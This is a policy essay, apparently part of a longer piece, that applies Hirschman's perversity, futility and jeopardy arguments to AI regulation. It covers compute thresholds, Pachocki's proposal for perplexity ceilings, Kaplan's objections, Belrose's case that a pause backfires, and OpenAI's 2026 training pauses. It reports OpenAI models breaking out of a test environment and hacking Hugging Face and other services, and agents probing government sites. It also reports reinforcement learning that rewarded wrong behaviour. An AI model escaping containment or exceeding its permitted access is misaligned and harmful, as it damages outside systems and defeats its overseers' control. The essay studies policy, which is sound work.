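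Newsom was thus largely right that size would be a poor guide, and others soon made the same point. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that new laws in the United States, Europe and China mostly assumed that AI would become more capable through larger training runs, while companies were turning to other methods.

None of this shows that a safety law made AI less safe. SB 1047 never took effect, so it cannot have led Anthropic to train smaller models. In 2025 Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which kept the same 10^26 threshold, and a company might stay below that threshold to avoid the paperwork. But Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which any company would want regardless of the law. I would need evidence that someone kept models just under the threshold, or dropped a precaution because of the law, before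 calling this more than a gap in the law's coverage.

 

The state could also have corrected this gap, because SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing threshold from January 2027. Newsom's objection supports a wider or more flexible rule, much as the evidence on pension defaults supported a higher default. It is a weaker reason to have no rule, since a veto leaves the large models uncovered as well.

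### A limit based on prediction

If better algorithms make computing power a poor measure, one answer is to measure what training achieves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed such a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. AI companies first train a model to predict a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Pachocki argues that most of a model's abilities draw on what it learns during pretraining.

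Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on a series of ceilings, set by loss and other measures, and each would promise to stay below the next ceiling until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to start this process, even though the figures help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes approving reactions from staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One staff member thought perplexity was a better guide than computing power because so much progress now comes from using computing power more efficiently.

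Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures in reply. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the three objections he also raised. Two of them are about futility. The first is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. The second is that companies could easily make their loss figures look worse without weakening the model.

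The remaining objection is a true perversity argument. Kaplan expects companies that can't improve pretraining to put more into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed exercise can reward a model for the wrong behaviour. Kaplan wrote that this "may be a more dangerous path", a remark that The Rupture Brief quoted in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes Anthropic's related worry that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

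This argument does well on the first two of the four questions for judging a claim of perversity. The limit is meant to keep AI under human control, and Kaplan predicts it would reduce that control, so the predicted harm is to the outcome the limit is meant to protect. The mechanism is specific, and there is some evidence for it. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and reports signs that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

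The size of the offset is unknown, and the evidence supports little more than Kaplan's "may". Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training, even though no limit was in force. Companies will rely heavily on reinforcement learning with or without a limit, so the effect of a limit depends on how much more of it they would do. They would also be applying it to a weaker pretrained model. A less capable model that behaves somewhat worse could be safer or more dangerous than a much more capable one that behaves better.

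Whether anyone would notice in time depends on what else the companies measure. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Those measures would reveal a shift to reinforcement learning, which could then count against the limit. Pachocki had already allowed for "other measurements", so the objection applies fully only to a limit based on loss alone.

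### The charge that industry repeats itself

Supporters of regulation sometimes answer such objections by saying that the industry is repeating stock arguments. Hirschman's book seems well suited to that reply, but few established writers appear to have applied it to AI by name. Two works from 2026 come close, a study of US Senate hearings on AI and a November piece by Rubenstein, but both mostly describe claims that AI's advance is inevitable. Such claims are a form of the futility thesis and also resemble its progressive counterpart, the claim that history is on the reformer's side. Their frequency is little evidence of how often people say that safety laws backfire.

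Knowing who is making the objection does not help much either. Kaplan works for an AI company and was criticising a competitor's proposal, but shares the proposal's aim, gave figures, and asked for more measurement. Anyone who dismissed the objection as an industry talking point would miss a real weakness in a limit based on loss.

A speaker's interests are still a good reason to look for the missing evidence. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and others objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that the law should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. In the game between developer and specialist, a rule on applications alone can benefit the developer at the specialist's expense, and if the rule is weak, the product becomes less safe. Large developers who ask for rules on applications only may have good reasons, but the formal argument for backfiring applies to the rule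 they prefer rather than the one they oppose.

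## Claims that pausing AI would make it more dangerous

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the fullest early case that a pause in training more capable models would backfire. Belrose argued that a pause would push work towards less careful developers and countries, let computing power build up for a sudden jump in capability, and leave alignment researchers with only old models to study. These are perversity arguments in the strict sense, because she expected a pause to make catastrophe caused by AI more likely, when it is supposed to prevent it.

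Belrose took the danger seriously. She called sudden jumps in capability "very scary" and attributed almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to them. *We're not ready*, an essay on the same forum, puts the risk from misaligned AI above 10% and still warns that some kinds of pause could make matters worse. Calling such people reactionaries does not answer their argument, because they share the goal of those who support a pause and disagree about how to reach it.

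Most of Belrose's predictions concern the pause she thought governments would actually adopt, in which a few Western countries restrict training, other countries carry on, and nobody restricts chips. She assumed a pause would cap models at GPT-4's level, and described GPT-4 as a model "which we can already align pretty well". In July 2026, however, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development.

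### Work that moves elsewhere

Belrose expected illegal labs in the pausing countries to rent computers abroad, and the least cautious researchers to join foreign companies, perhaps remotely. Belrose also expected other governments to subsidise AI to get ahead during the pause. These are all forms of displacement, and simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much displacement a pause could withstand.

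Suppose developers in one country do 100 units of AI work, each carrying a risk of 1. A pause on the largest training runs lowers the risk of the work that stays to 0.7 per unit, but any work that moves abroad carries a risk of 2 per unit. If nothing moves, total risk falls from 100 to 70. Each unit that moves adds 1.3, so the pause raises total risk only if more than 23% of the work moves (0.3/1.3).

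| Pause | Share of work that moves | Risk per moved unit | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 100 |
| One country, little movement | 10% | 2 | 83 |
| One country, much movement | 30% | 2 | 109 |
| Verified international pause | 5% | 4 | 86.5 |

The last row assumes that governments can detect most large training runs, so little work escapes, but that the people who hide it are especially careless. With a risk of 4 per hidden unit, a pause would backfire once about 9% of the work was hidden. An international pause can therefore withstand less evasion in this example, and depends on verification to keep evasion low. Supporters of a pause in 2023 generally proposed to limit evasion by tracking advanced chips and denying them to countries that stayed out. Belrose replied that enforcement would get harder each year as chips became cheaper and smaller.

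The one-country result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that foreign work only replaces domestic work. If no domestic work moves abroad but the pause prompts foreign governments to start new projects, 15 new units at a risk of 2 are enough to cancel the benefit. The second is that work abroad is more dangerous. A less careful developer with far fewer chips may build much weaker models, and if its work carries a risk below 1, the total risk cannot rise above its original level, however much work moves abroad.

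A commenter on Belrose's essay said she had attacked a straw man, because supporters saw a national pause as a stopgap on the way to international rules. In the example, a year of the bad national pause adds 9 units of risk, and each year of the international pause removes 13.5. If the international pause would last two years, a year of the national pause lowers expected risk when it raises the chance of an international one by more than about 33 percentage points. Belrose thought an international agreement very unlikely, since every country would gain by refusing to sign or by cheating.

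AI companies have made similar points about themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view in the industry that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can slow down alone. According to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. A summary from Fudan University adds that Anthropic expected a pause by one lab to accomplish much less. That is closer to futility than to perversity, because a lone pause would backfire only if it led rivals to speed up or become more careless.

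### Progress that builds up during a pause

The compute overhang argument starts from the fact that a ban on training does not stop chips from improving. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, developers could buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI capability could jump before anyone had tested models of intermediate capability.

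Under the same assumption, computing power per dollar would rise by only about 15% during a six-month pause and 32% during a one-year pause, so hardware progress alone is a strong argument only against a long pause.

Better algorithms could make the overhang grow much faster, and Kaplan's account of recent progress at Anthropic suggests that they matter more than Belrose's calculation allows. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Over two years, better methods would multiply effective computing power by 9 and cheaper chips by about 1.7, for a combined factor of about 16, as much as Belrose's ten years of hardware progress. Because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, a ban on large training runs would probably slow this research, but it would not end it. *We're not ready* similarly says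 that ending a temporary ban that did not restrict algorithms, hardware or improvements to finished models might lead to "extraordinarily fast progress" and a more intense international race.

Even a large overhang does not by itself make AI more capable than it would have been without a pause. If capability normally rises by one point a month, it reaches 30 points after 30 months. If developers instead pause for two years and then gain five points a month for six months, they also reach 30 points at month 30, and their models are weaker until then. The pause backfires only if the harm from the fast climb exceeds the benefit of two more years to prepare. Belrose thought it might, because developers can use a well-tested generation of models to help check the next one when progress is gradual, but after a big jump the older models may be too weak to help.

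Her argument also assumed that progress would be gradual without a pause, which looks less certain now. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the employees warned in their petition of AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. If that happens without a pause, progress would be rapid in both cases, but the rapid progress would start later with a pause.

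The obvious remedy is to lift a pause in stages, or to limit chips and research as well as training. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage a careful schedule, especially with foreign rivals catching up. This makes Hirschman's point about learning from mistakes harder to apply, because governments can usually repeal a policy that is going badly, but repealing a pause after an overhang has built up sets off the danger.

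History would be a better guide if another technology had been halted while its main inputs kept improving. Germany's suspension of nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident is a poor comparison, since reactors do not become rapidly cheaper to build while they stand idle. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses it to illustrate a different worry, that governments may extend a temporary halt and never lift it. A critic can fear either a permanent pause or a disastrous restart, but the same pause cannot lead to both, because a permanent one would prevent any sudden jump in AI progress.

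### Alignment research without newer models

Belrose's third and most direct mechanism is the effect of a pause on alignment research. Researchers learn by trying a method on a model, seeing where it fails and trying again, so if a pause keeps them on older models, they cannot discover problems that appear only in more capable ones. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no generally capable models to examine and mostly worked on theory. She judged that most of this work had led nowhere.

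The events of 2026 support part of this. Researchers studying GPT-4 could not have watched it carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned from the incident that its models could find and exploit new routes into real systems, and it redesigned its security accordingly. But it learned this through a break-in at five outside services. Learning by building more capable models is safe only as long as the failures are small enough to survive. Belrose feared a jump in capability large enough that they would not be.

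A pause starting in late 2026 would also hold back research less than one starting in 2023, because researchers would have much stronger models to work on. Those models still misbehave in ways nobody fully understands, so there is plenty to study without building the next one. This effect on research would grow as the pause went on and researchers ran out of open questions about existing models.

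Some people conclude that governments should pause AI, but only at the last possible moment, when the AI available to help with safety research is as good as it can be. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* sets out this view and calls it very questionable. One difficulty is that nobody knows which moment is the last. If waiting another year would improve the research by 20% but carry a 5% chance of waiting too long, the choice would depend on how much the research is worth, and in practice nobody knows either percentage.

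Koopman and Frazier (2026), of the Abundance Institute, claim more broadly that people understand a technology only "by building and deploying it". They say the world has already run the experiment, since nobody paused, the predicted catastrophes did not happen, and safety improved through use. This is fair evidence against anyone who predicted a disaster by now, but it cannot show that a pause would have made AI more dangerous, because there was no pause to compare against. A pause on training would also leave companies free to deploy all the models they already have and learn from them.

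### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice halted some of its training, which gives a little direct evidence. The press described the first halt as a two-week pause in AI training, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower pause, in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the statement on August 18, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. It had also stopped its advanced models from running code or using internet tools inside its research systems, then restored these activities case by case.

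OpenAI used the time to separate risky work from the internet and extend automated monitoring, which it estimated added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. It moved safety and alignment work into the new secure systems first. So a developer can keep studying its models while its riskiest training is halted, whereas Belrose's third argument is that a pause would prevent such study. But some work on Astra, the new model, stayed suspended for longer, and OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays" in its research.

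OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Astra existed before the pause, so its release was not a sudden jump caused by an overhang. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models again later that month, after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. Training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, by the dates in Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later and said it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

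The second incident shows that the first round of safeguards was not enough, but not that the first pause did harm. Without that pause, OpenAI would presumably have had weaker safeguards in September.

These halts are very weak evidence about displacement or overhang. They lasted days or weeks, OpenAI could end them whenever it liked, and its staff had no reason to leave for a company abroad. Its main rival, Anthropic, carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Anthropic might well have said the same if OpenAI had not slowed down, so this is not evidence that the pause moved any work. A legal pause lasting years would give competitors and investors much stronger reasons to react.

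### Advocacy that speeds AI up

The perversity thesis can be applied to campaigners as well as to laws. Landau-Taylor (2025) argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the people most afraid of superintelligent AI had done more than anyone to hasten it, because they inspired others to build it by spreading the belief that it was possible and immensely powerful.

The evidence is personal and financial connections. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, met its founder at an event held by an institute that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped create. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2017 a foundation closely tied to the safety movement directed $30 million to OpenAI, and in 2021 several people who shared the movement's concerns left to start Anthropic. Landau-Taylor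 also recalls asking two leading campaigners in 2013 whether their warnings might speed AI up. Both agreed this was plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk.

This mechanism is better documented than those in most perversity arguments, but the size of its effect is still unknown. Other companies had commercial reasons to build the same technology and might have done so a year later, or five. An estimate of the overall effect on safety would also have to include the alignment research that the founders brought into these labs.

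The record is also stronger evidence against investing in AI labs or sending them talented recruits, which plainly helps them grow, than against lobbying for a law that stops them from training larger models. Landau-Taylor objects to lobbying on separate grounds, arguing that a government convinced AI will decide humanity's future will develop it for the military. Lobbying would then have the opposite of its intended effect, but this is a forecast, and it depends on officials accepting the campaigners' claims about AI's power while ignoring their claims about its danger.

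### The arguments of late 2026

After the summer's incidents, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google calling for a pause. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) replied in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* that a pause would let cyberattackers catch up with defenders. Londoño argued that a well-staffed group of attackers can make up for a slightly weaker model with more labour, so defenders need the best models to stay ahead.

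Londoño's argument about AI-assisted attacks is a perversity argument if the pause aims to reduce harm from such attacks, and a jeopardy argument if it aims only to stop AI systems from escaping human control. Either way, the argument holds only if attackers keep improving while defenders do not. That could happen if attackers obtained new models from countries outside the pause or got better at using old ones. But defenders would also get better at using old models, and if nobody trained stronger ones, attackers would not have them either. Londoño does not estimate how these effects balance. His other examples, such as AI-designed viruses that kill drug-resistant bacteria, are benefits that a pause might delay. Such delays would be drawbacks of a pause, but they would not show that it increases the harm it is meant to reduce.

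Cato's September contribution, *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026), makes the milder claim that society has found better ways to handle such concerns than shutting down innovation. That does not imply that a pause would increase the danger.

Matthew Petti made the stronger claim in the libertarian magazine Reason the same month, under the headline "The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe". Petti argued that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly and deprive the public of the knowledge and tools to defend itself. The objection to monopoly fits Hirschman's jeopardy thesis, since competition and accountability are valuable for reasons other than safety. The loss of defences could be a real perverse effect, though Petti and supporters of a pause do not mean quite the same thing by safety. Petti is sceptical that superintelligence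 will overwhelm humanity and worries more about how people will use AI.

Fears of tyranny are harder to classify. Belrose later clarified that she would oppose even a successful global pause, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. If the purpose of a pause is to stop AI from killing everyone, this is a jeopardy argument. But many supporters of a pause want to prevent any permanent ruin of humanity's future, which would include lasting tyranny, and by that standard it is a perversity argument. The critic would still have to show that a pause adds more risk of such ruin than it removes, and AI without a pause could also help a government or company seize lasting power.

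Some plans fall between a general pause and no limits. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that the signers of the July petition he had spoken to did not want a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a general pause in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He instead proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. On Belrose's hardware figures, a 90-day wait would add about 7% to the computing power a dollar buys, so a large overhang would need another cause. Displacement would still be a problem if the rule covered only American companies.

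Katja Grace, a researcher who has long urged people to consider slowing AI down, argued in November that the stakes of over-regulating AI are tiny compared with those of under-regulating it. If AI could end humanity, even a small reduction in that risk could justify much lost income and delayed medicine. This resembles the "imminent danger" argument Hirschman warned reformers against, but it is a good answer to critics like Huddleston, whose main concern is lost innovation. It doesn't answer Belrose, because higher stakes make it more important to know whether a pause is likely to lower or raise the risk. If a pause has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by two percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by two, it lowers the expected risk by 0.4 points. If those odds are reversed, it raises the expected risk by the same amount.
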